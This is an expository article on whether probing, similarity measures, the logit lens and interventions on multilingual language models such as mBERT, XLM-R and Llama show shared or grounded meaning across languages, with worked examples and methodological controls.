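# Do probes of multilingual language models reveal grounded meaning?

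## What does it mean to look for grounded meaning inside a multilingual model?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that uses a single set of parameters to compute which words are probable in a text, in many languages. Since about 2019, researchers have repeatedly found that translations of the same sentence produce similar internal states in such models. Some take this as evidence that the model has captured what the sentences mean. Others reply that a system with only text to learn from has no access to what the text is about. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because "captures meaning" can refer to at least five different claims.

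An example makes the claims easier to tell apart. Linguists call the mixing of languages within a conversation or a sentence code-switching, or code-mixing. Laureano De Leon, Tayyar Madabushi and Lee (2024), in *Code-Mixed Probes Show How Pre-Trained Models Generalise On Code-Switched Text*, collected posts in Spanglish, a mix of Spanish and English, from the social network X. They published tidied versions of the posts with translations into both languages. One tidied post reads "First you gotta inhalar el aire hacia los pulmones". Its English translation is "First you gotta inhale the air into your lungs", and its Spanish translation is "Primero tienes que inhalar el aire hacia los pulmones". On one influential account of code-switching, one language supplies the grammatical frame and the other fills places in it. It isn't obvious which language supplies the frame here, because the subject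 and "gotta" are English and everything from the verb "inhalar" on is Spanish.

### From text to hidden states

Before a model processes a sentence, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training sets these numbers. The model estimates the probability of every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together. Things such as air and lungs enter this process only as words.

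The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. With $h_\ell$ for a token's vector after layer $\ell$, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the second from a feed-forward network, which works on each token by itself. So the vector for "aire" starts out much the same in every sentence, and after a few layers it also reflects the words around it. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In a model that predicts the next token, a last step turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

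$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here LN rescales the state, the matrix $W_U$ gives each vocabulary item a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

mBERT, the multilingual version of Google's model BERT, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per state. If each of the nine words in the Spanglish sentence were a single token, the sentence would produce 12 × 9 × 768, or about 83,000, numbers. To compare whole sentences, researchers usually condense these numbers first. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, averaged the states of a sentence's tokens to get one vector per layer.

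A model is multilingual mostly because of its training data. mBERT learned from the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with one shared vocabulary of word pieces. Pires and colleagues stress that its input doesn't mark the language and that its training doesn't explicitly push translations towards similar states. Any similarity between those states is a by-product of training. Languages are also unequally represented in the data. *MrBERT* (2026) describes a recent multilingual model trained on 6.1 trillion tokens, about two thirds of them English and under a tenth Spanish. Tokenizers tend to favour languages with more data too, and split words of the others into more and smaller pieces.

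mBERT and its successor XLM-R are encoders. Their training consists largely of filling in masked words from the text on both sides. Today's chat systems rest on generative models, which predict the next token from the ones before it; a multilingual example is *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which covers 35 languages. The difference matters for anyone comparing hidden states. In an encoder the state for "First" can already reflect "pulmones" at the other end of the sentence. In a generative model it can't, and only the last token's state has the whole sentence behind it. A finding about one kind of model therefore needs checking in the other, and Laureano De Leon and colleagues, for instance, tested only encoders.

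### Reading states and changing them

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. To look for the content of the Spanglish sentence, they could record the hidden states at some layer for a few thousand sentences, half about breathing in and half about breathing out, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the information is decodable at that layer. Researchers disagree about how much a good score proves, partly because a flexible probe can learn a task with little help from the hidden states.

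The other basic tool is intervention: change a hidden state while the model runs and see what happens to the output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, did this for the choice of language. At each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small generative model, he found the direction $d$ that best separates English states from Spanish ones, and then moved the states along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

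where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along $d$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At layer 17, with $\alpha = 3$, English prompts produced output that a language classifier scored as fully Spanish. A control is essential here, because a large enough push in any direction can derail a model. For English and Chinese, a push along the language direction at layer 18 gave text in which 99% of the characters were Chinese, against 3% for a random push of the same size.

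Adding a direction in this way is called steering, and replacing a state with one from another run of the model is called activation patching. Srivastav's direction represents the language of a text, so we learn little about the text's meaning from his result, but researchers can use the same kind of test to study meaning.

### The grounding problem, and why a second language seemed to help

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could have meaning within the system that manipulates them, independently of the people who interpret them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad thought learning a second language this way would be difficult but possible, since codebreakers do something similar by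 drawing on a first language and experience of the world. He thought learning a first language this way would be impossible. The symbol grounding problem, which underlies the interest in meaning, is how the meaning of symbols can rest on anything besides more symbols. Harnad applied it to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he did not count neural networks among them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem returns for language models, with vectors in place of symbols, but they think such models can overcome it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that the models only circumvent the problem, by relying on text that its human authors had already grounded.

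Multilingual text seemed to offer a way to test part of this. If a model tracked only which English words appear near "lungs", we would not expect its internal state to stay the same when the sentence is translated into Spanish. A representation that stays the same across languages cannot depend on one language's word forms. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, took the idea from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "Morning star" and "evening star" present the same planet in different ways, and a person who knows this will give the same answers about it under either name. A language model has no access to the planet, but researchers can still check whether it treats the two names, or two translations, as being about the same thing. Laureano De Leon and colleagues expected text that mixes languages to be an especially good test, because patterns specific to one language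 help less when the language changes mid-sentence.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. As Ohmer and colleagues concede, a model could master each language separately and answer consistently without any shared meaning. Similar hidden states would be evidence against that, but it is unclear how much they would help Harnad's learner. A learner who knows neither Chinese nor Spanish could also be given a Chinese/Spanish dictionary, match words between the two languages, and still have no idea what any of them is about.

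### Five claims about one sentence

The weakest claim is that the meaning can be decoded. For the Spanglish sentence, a probe would have to recover from the hidden states that the sentence is about drawing air in, and it would have to work on sentences outside its training data. This is easy to achieve because the word "inhalar" is in the input, so a probe may succeed on the first layer. A word list might do as well as the probe.

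A further claim is that the model represents the meaning similarly across languages. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models learn a common space where inputs with similar meanings lie near one another, whatever their language. The mixed, English and Spanish versions should then lie closer to one another than to "First you gotta exhale the air from your lungs", even though that sentence shares seven of its nine words with the English version. Decodability doesn't guarantee this. One probe might detect breathing in along one direction in the English states and another might detect it along an unrelated direction in the Spanish states, and both could score perfectly. Closeness can also come from shared or similar-looking words. The mixed sentence shares six of its nine words with the Spanish version, and "inhalar" and "aire" look a lot like "inhale" and "air".

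Even if the states line up for the right reason, the model may not use what they have in common. To test this, one could take the state that supposedly represents breathing in from a run on the Spanish sentence, patch it into a run on the English sentence about exhaling, and ask whether the lungs end up fuller or emptier. If the model uses this representation to answer, the answer should flip and little else should change. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) points out that many studies of shared components skipped this step.

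Some direct evidence also suggests that similar representations need not bring the expected benefits. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models on one or two languages each and varied the tokenizer. Tokenizers that gave the second language more of the vocabulary made the models' internal states for translations more similar in the early and middle layers. Yet how much a model gained or lost in one language from training on the other hardly changed. The separation between similarity and benefit is incomplete, since better tokenization also led models to share more of the neurons behind particular facts. Gains from training also differ from a model's use of a representation while answering, so the result is more a reason for caution about inferring use from similarity than a test of that inference.

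Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a model's state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. For example, a model might produce its state for breathing out when given "inhalar", Spanish for "inhale", and answer wrongly as a result.

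A model might also be wrong in every language at once. Ohmer and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose correct answer is Rabat. A model that answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German is consistent but wrong. So to show that a model's representations match the world, researchers have to compare them with something other than the model's own answers in another language. For the breathing sentence, they might use anatomy and check whether the states for nose, windpipe and lungs reflect the order in which air passes through them. Researchers have made similar comparisons for colours and spatial relations, with some success. Even a close match wouldn't settle whether the meaning is grounded, because grounding requires a connection to actual air and lungs, and theories differ on what that connection has to be.

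It is harder still to tell whether the model understands the sentence, because there is no agreed test. One could test whether it can explain why a swimmer under water should ignore the instruction, or whether it can recognise someone following it in a video. Some people would say the model can't understand the sentence unless it has breathed. Coelho Mollo and Millière are optimistic about grounding, but they think grounded internal states are probably not enough for understanding.

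Among the five claims, a later one can be true even if an earlier one is false. A person who speaks only Spanish understands how to inhale without having any representation shared with English. A model could use the meaning of the sentence in both languages through two separate representations. Its states could mirror anatomy accurately in a part of the network that has no effect on the output. A model can also use information in a form too complicated for a simple probe to recover.

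## What can a successful probe show, and what can it not?

A high probe score can come from shared meaning, but it can also come from things that have little to do with meaning. The same is true of the other two main methods for reading hidden states, which are computing how similar two states are and applying the model's output layer to a state from the middle of the network.

### When the probe learns the task

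The most common trained probe is a linear classifier. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$p(\text{label}\mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where training sets the vector $b$ and the matrix $A$, which has one row of weights per label. For the breathing example, $A$ would have two rows, one for breathing in and one for breathing out. If the property is a quantity, a linear regressor $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$ does the same job. Some researchers use small neural networks instead, because these can find information that a linear probe misses. They can also do more of the work themselves.

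Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising a label for each word. They probed ELMo, an English language model, for parts of speech, using 45 categories such as noun and verb. For comparison, they built a control task in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "lungs" might always be labelled an adverb. Knowledge of English doesn't help with random labels, so a probe can only recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

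| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network has the highest accuracy but gives the weakest evidence, since it does almost as well on random labels. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself. Claims about which layer of a multilingual model represents meaning could have the same problem.

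Control tasks are now fairly standard, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes one for MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset. A probe has low selectivity when it does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task even though other tests had rated it the least able to learn a task on its own. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. That assumption seems to me only partly right, so I wouldn't treat low selectivity as a refutation, because it leaves open where the score came from.

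High selectivity rules out memorised words, but a probe may still exploit another shortcut, which needs its own control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead a model to the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. A multilingual study could likewise shuffle labels among sentences of the same language, length and topic.

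For regression, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the items, trains the probe again, and repeats this ten times. The score is then the share of the control error that the real probe eliminates:

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

### Information that was already in the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. Let $S$ be a sentence and $T$ the property of interest. The mutual information $I(T;S)$ is the amount by which knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, and processing can lose information about $T$ but can't add any. If no two sentences produce exactly the same states, which is a mild assumption, then the sentence is in principle recoverable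 from the states, and nothing gets lost either:

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

If a network keeps different sentences apart, its hidden states contain exactly as much information about the property as the text does. This is true even if the network's weights are random. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a model has captured meaning just from the presence of this information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can train. Pimentel and colleagues see no real difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They also object to selectivity because it penalises memorisation, and memorising words is part of knowing a language.

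Pimentel and colleagues then compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, in eleven languages. They estimated how much grammatical information each model's representations contain. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages. In Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. BERT's hidden states also identify the word, so they should contain at least as much information as the fastText vectors, but the probe had failed to extract all of it from limited data. For grammatical relations between words, the estimate for BERT was higher in every language, by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues took these results as a reason to study how easily a probe can extract information, though they did not offer a way to measure that ease.

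Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, did. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, train again on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and $m$ block boundaries $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the total length is

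$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}})$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern, the code is short.

On ELMo's lowest layer, where states don't yet reflect context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Accuracy alone would therefore favour the random labels, but code length, where shorter is better, favoured the real ones, which took 173 kilobits compared with 302. In a separate comparison, a probe on an ELMo layer with random weights came within about two percentage points of the accuracy of a probe on the trained layer, but it needed 294 kilobits rather than 192.

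This is a good reply to the objection because it asks how hard the information is to extract instead of whether it is present. The answer still depends on the type of probe that Alice and Bob agree on, although Voita and Titov's results were stable across ten probe settings. *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly argues that researchers should judge accuracy and complexity together, since either one alone is easy to game.

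### A control for meaning

Random labels are a rather crude control for meaning because they destroy the regular way in which a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts. Jin and Rinard (2023) found a way to preserve that regularity in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training text gave five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final one, but never showed the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grid pairs.

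Jin and Rinard probed the model's hidden states as it generated a program, looking for the robot's position and direction at that point and whether it faced an obstacle. A probe with one hidden layer scored an average of 79.1% across these features. But the states might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe, trained on the correct answers, might have learned to carry out those instructions itself.

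To test this, they changed what the instructions mean but not the programs. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In a more extreme version, all five instructions changed meaning, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They ran the programs again under the new meanings and trained new probes to find the robot's new positions in the old hidden states. If those states held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have done about as well as the original.

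| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The new probes did worse in every case, which is evidence that the model contributed some of the semantics, though it is hard to say how much. We would expect the small gap in the middle column even if the model tracks the robot, because swapping left and right mostly mirrors the robot's path. The larger gap might arise partly because the changed programs are harder to follow. I think a gap that grows as the model improves is more convincing evidence, and Jin and Rinard found one.

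Early in training, the model wrote the same program for every specification. Probes scored well at that stage, but equally well with left and right swapped. They began to score better with the original meanings than with the swapped ones later, as the model became able to write correct programs.

A raw score of 79.1% would be a poor summary of the result, because a probe for the wrong meanings can reach 76.7%. Jin and Rinard changed only the probe's labels, not the model's hidden states, so their result shows what a probe can decode from those states but not what the model uses.

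### Similarity scores

Studies of translation often skip the trained probe and compare hidden states directly. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two states:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two states is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. In the models that Srivastav steered, which have 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.9 between the states for a sentence and its translation therefore looks remarkable.

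It may not be, because hidden states are far from random directions. They often share a large component that has nothing to do with the particular sentence. Suppose every state is the sum of a common vector $m$ and a part $e$ specific to the sentence, and that the specific parts of unrelated sentences are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other. The cosine between two unrelated sentences is then

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

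If $m$ is three times as long as $e$, this comes to 0.9.

The remedy is a baseline of random pairs. Researchers shuffle the translations, so that each English sentence is paired with the Spanish version of some other sentence, and compute the average cosine again. If true translations score 0.94 and shuffled pairs 0.90, only the difference is evidence about the sentences. Researchers can also subtract the common vector before computing the cosines. In this example, the average then drops to 0 for unrelated sentences and 0.4 for translations, a real but much less striking similarity. With two languages, it makes sense to subtract each language's own average, because the common component may differ between them.

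Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole sets of states. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) made it popular for neural networks. Let $X$ hold the states of $n$ English sentences, one per row, and $Y$ the states of their Spanish translations in the same order, after subtracting the mean of each column. The linear version, which *System identification of neural systems* (2023) also uses, is

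$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent recipe is easier to picture. Make a table of how similar each English sentence is to every other English sentence, make the same table for Spanish, and take the cosine between the two centred tables. A score near 1 means that the sentences have the same arrangement in both languages.

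*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that rotating or uniformly rescaling one set of states leaves CKA unchanged. This limits what CKA can show about a shared representation. If the Spanish states were the English ones after a suitable 90-degree rotation, CKA would be 1, yet every sentence would have a cosine of 0 with its translation, and a probe trained on English would generally fail on Spanish. CKA also needs a baseline from shuffled sentence pairs, because it can be high even for unrelated states. For 100 sentences whose states are independent random vectors of 768 numbers, the formula gives about 0.88. Researchers disagree about how best to calibrate the score.

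### Reading a state through the output layer

The logit lens needs no training at all. It applies the model's last step, from hidden state to word probabilities, at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

One could give a generative model the text "First you gotta inhalar el" and check at each layer whether "aire" or "air" is more probable as the next word.

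The method assumes that the output layer can decode intermediate states, which may not be true in early layers. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compare it with the tuned lens, which first learns to translate each layer's states into the format of the final layer. This addresses the mismatch in format, but the translation can pull intermediate evidence towards the model's final output. A word may also consist of several tokens, so Bayazit and colleagues add up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin it. However, "inhale" and "inhalar" can begin with the same token, which then doesn't distinguish the two languages. Even a perfect reading would show only which word the model favours next, which is narrower than what it represents about the sentence. Bayazit and colleagues also found that different probes give different results for which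 language dominates the same hidden states.

### Decodable but unused

Even if a probe passes every control described so far, the model may not use the information the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs with past-tense main verbs, so that tense could not help with the task. When they then probed for tense, the probe reached 82.8% with one type of network, against 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

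Much of that information came from the word vectors with which the networks started. When Ravichander and colleagues began with random vectors instead, the two scores fell to about 63% and 64%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial version of the task, a network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect this noise well above chance. These were small recurrent networks with a narrow task. Far more information is useful for a language model's training task, but a probe's ability to decode information still doesn't show that the model uses it.

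Amnesic probing tests more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing the property from the hidden states and checking whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with the states that BERT's output layer takes as input. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

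A probe of BERT identified with 85.1% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. When researchers removed this information, BERT's word prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The input in this test included the words BERT was predicting, but even when the researchers hid those words, removing the information lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. So the output layer barely relies on this information, although earlier layers may have used it. Across six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the property's importance for prediction.

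Removing information about grammatical relations cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions instead cut accuracy to 12.3%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random deletion did even more damage than targeted deletion. They then tried two gentler methods, which delete only 41 directions, one per label. Accuracy fell to 79.5% with one method and 86.8% with the other, while random deletions of the same size left it near 94%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original drop suggested. Patching and steering avoid some of these problems because they don't simply delete information.

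### What translations share besides meaning

Translations share features, such as names and numbers, that a probe can use without relying on meaning. Srivastav's test sentences come from FLORES-200, a widely used collection of translated sentences. One mentions "Dr. Ehud Ur", a professor at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and most of those names look the same in Spanish. Even his Chinese example about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize contains the digits "2016". A program that matched only names and numbers could pair many such sentences correctly.

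Languages with the same script also share tokens, and cognates such as "inhale" and "inhalar" add to the overlap. Conversely, Bayazit and colleagues warn that apparent differences between languages may come from script, tokenization or subject matter, though their own results were similar across subject areas.

Unrelated sentences tend to have higher cosine similarity when they are longer, because averaging over more tokens cancels more of what is specific to each token and leaves the common component. If each token's vector is the sum of a common vector and a specific part of equal length, and the specific parts are unrelated, then two unrelated four-token sentences have a cosine of about 0.8, and two unrelated 25-token sentences about 0.96. Scores from datasets with different sentence lengths are therefore not comparable without a baseline for each dataset.

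Topic is harder to control. A Spanish sentence about diabetes will probably resemble any English sentence about diabetes more than one about football, so finding that translations are more similar than random pairs may show only that the model represents topics. Finally, translators tend to follow the wording and order of the original, which makes translated test sentences more alike than texts that people wrote independently in two languages.

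### Controls worth reporting

For these multilingual confounds, a study can do the following:

| Confound | Control |
|---|---|
| Script and cognates | Report pairs with different scripts separately, and leave out words with similar spellings |
| Names and numbers | Remove them, or swap them so that they point to the wrong translation |
| Sentence length | Match shuffled pairs for length in every language |
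| Topic | Add sentences on the same topic that say something different |
| Translated test data | Add texts written independently in each language |

A multilingual study that trains a probe should keep the words that carry the property in the training data out of the test data, as Ravichander and colleagues did, both within and across languages. It should report selectivity or code length alongside accuracy, and run the same probe on the model's word vectors and on an untrained copy of the model. If it reports similarity scores, it should also publish the shuffled baseline. If it claims that the model uses the property, it should compare its intervention with a random one of the same size.

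A demanding version of the breathing example would train the probe on English sentences and test it on Hindi ones, with inhaling and exhaling described in similar words. The baseline would use a bilingual dictionary to translate the Hindi word by word, then apply a simple word-counting classifier. If the baseline does just as well, word translation is enough to explain the probe's success.

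## Do models represent the same meaning alike in different languages?

Soon after multilingual BERT (mBERT) appeared, researchers began to train it on a task in one language and test it in another. In 2019, Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT (continued training the whole model) to label parts of speech, using examples from a single language. A version fine-tuned only on Urdu labelled Hindi words with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for a version fine-tuned on Hindi. The two languages are closely related, but Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari, so shared spellings can't explain the result.

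Accuracy was much lower for some other pairs. A model fine-tuned on English reached 87.1% on Bulgarian, which also has a different script, but only 49.4% on Japanese. Pires and colleagues suspected that word order was the reason, since English and Bulgarian usually place the verb between the subject and the object and Japanese places it last. Their averages only partly support this. Models fine-tuned on languages with the English order scored 81.6% on other languages with that order and 66.5% on verb-final ones, but models fine-tuned on verb-final languages scored about 64% on both groups.

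Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so these results don't tell us how alike the states were beforehand. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, left the model frozen and looked for grammatical trees in eleven languages. In "The nurse woke the doctor", the words "nurse" and "doctor" each attach to "woke", so they are two steps apart in the tree. The researchers trained a matrix $B$ to make

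$$\|B h_i - B h_j\|^2$$

as close as possible to the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$. They then reconstructed each tree from the distances and counted the correct links. When they trained $B$ on ten languages and tested it on the eleventh, it recovered 70.4% of links on average. Training on the test language itself gave 76.8%, and a copy of mBERT with random attention layers gave 52.9%. Chinese was much weaker, at 51.3% for the probe trained on other languages and 66.3% for the probe trained on Chinese.

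mBERT seems to represent a good deal of grammar in the same directions across languages. But a probe for meaning also has to distinguish sentences that have the same syntax tree, such as "The nurse woke the doctor" and "The nurse paid the doctor."

### Subtracting the language

Pires and colleagues had already tried something closer to meaning, which was to search for a sentence's translation by comparing hidden states. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, spelled out the assumption behind this. If a sentence $s$ in language $L$ has the averaged state $h(s,L)$, then

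$$h(s,L) \approx \mu_L + c(s)$$

where $\mu_L$ depends only on the language and $c(s)$ only on the content. If we average over many sentences in one language, their different contents should largely cancel out and leave something close to $\mu_L$. Subtracting that average from each state should then leave the content.

A toy example shows why this helps. Suppose a state had only two numbers:

| Sentence | State | After subtracting the language's mean |
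|---|---|---|
| English, breathing in | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| English, breathing out | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Spanish, breathing in | (5, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Spanish, breathing out | (3, 3) | (−1, 0) |

Before the subtraction, the English sentence about breathing in is 3.6 away from its Spanish translation but only 2.2 away from the Spanish sentence about breathing out, so a search for the nearest state picks the wrong one. Subtracting the English mean, (1, 1), from the English states and the Spanish mean, (4, 3), from the Spanish states makes translations coincide.

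Pires and colleagues estimated the offset between two languages from 5,000 pairs of parallel sentences. After they shifted the English states by that offset, the nearest German state belonged to the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers. Libovický and colleagues needed no parallel sentences to estimate the means, because they averaged over ordinary Wikipedia text in each language. (This works best if the texts are about similar things in every language, since otherwise the mean also contains some topic.) They searched for translations among 3,000 sentences, for all 30 ordered pairs of six languages:

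| Treatment of the states | Aligned word vectors (%) | mBERT (%) | XLM-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 77.6 | 88.3 |
| Subtract each language's mean | 49.6 | 83.8 | 92.3 |
| Learn a linear map from translations | 65.0 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The word vectors in the first column ignore context and were already aligned across languages with bilingual dictionaries. They are a baseline for word-by-word matching, and mBERT does much better. The last row overstates how alike the languages' states are, because a linear map can rotate and stretch one language's states to fit another's.

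The additive picture is also only approximate, because subtracting $\mu_L$ does not remove every difference between languages. After the subtraction, a linear classifier choosing among 73 languages still identified the language of mBERT states with 85.3% accuracy, down from 96.0%. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that a similar split worked for facts about cities in newer generative models.

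Libovický and colleagues also included a task that depends on finer differences. They compared English sentences with machine translations into German and tested whether the models' states for the two were less similar when the translation needed more correction. After centring, the correlation was 0.005 for mBERT and 0.001 for XLM-R, and the learned map raised it only to 0.163 and 0.190. Some corrections concern only style or grammar, so counting them is an imperfect measure of meaning. Even so, these results are much weaker than those for retrieval. The researchers concluded that the learned map captures only rough correspondence in meaning, and noted that spotting keywords could be enough for retrieval.

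Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, examined the space as a whole, using XLM-R and 88 languages. For each language $A$ they computed the mean $\mu_A$ and the main directions $V_A$ along which its token states vary. The median language needed 335 directions out of 768. They then replaced each state $x$ by its projection

$$\text{Proj}_A(x) = V_A V_A^\top (x-\mu_A) + \mu_A$$

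and checked how well the model could still predict words. With a language's own directions and mean, prediction got only slightly worse. With another language's directions and mean, it got much worse. With another language's directions but the original mean, the damage in the middle layers was moderate, so much of the difference between languages there lay in their means. From the sixth to the eleventh layer, the centred spaces differed by no more than a rotation of about five degrees would produce.

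Two languages could still share the same directions even if their sentences were arranged differently along them. In the toy example, Spanish would still occupy the same line if its two sentences swapped places. Chang and colleagues also found that some shared directions encode a token's position in the text or its part of speech, which could account for part of the overlap. Their result therefore supports a claim about shared meaning mainly when combined with the retrieval results.

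### The semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* extended the question from encoders to generative models. Wu and colleagues took the name from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from the different senses. They propose that a language model converts different kinds of input into a common space in its middle layers, processes them there, and converts the result back near the output.

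For their first test, Wu and colleagues used 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs from professionally translated news. They took the state of the last token as the state of the sentence. Their prediction was relative. If $w$ is an English sentence, $w'$ its Chinese translation and $u'$ an unrelated Chinese sentence, then

$$\text{sim}(h(w),h(w')) > \text{sim}(h(w),h(u'))$$

At each layer, they subtracted the average cosine similarity of non-matching pairs from that of true translations. They did this for Llama-2 and Llama-3, whose training data are mostly English; Baichuan-2, whose data are mostly Chinese; and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. True translations were more similar than non-matching pairs in every model, and the difference was largest in the middle layers.

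The second test used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to an intermediate layer's states to show which words it would favour. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese texts and compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. Neither was more probable than chance in the early layers, but the English token was clearly more probable from about layer 17 to layer 31. They repeated the analysis for whole languages on 10,000 sentences and found that the pattern depends on the training data. Baichuan-2 favoured Chinese in its middle layers when it processed English. In BLOOM's middle layers, no language dominated and the favoured tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. BLOOM's states for translations were still similar, so that similarity doesn't seem to depend on a dominant language. Researchers disagree about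 whether any of these results show translation through English.

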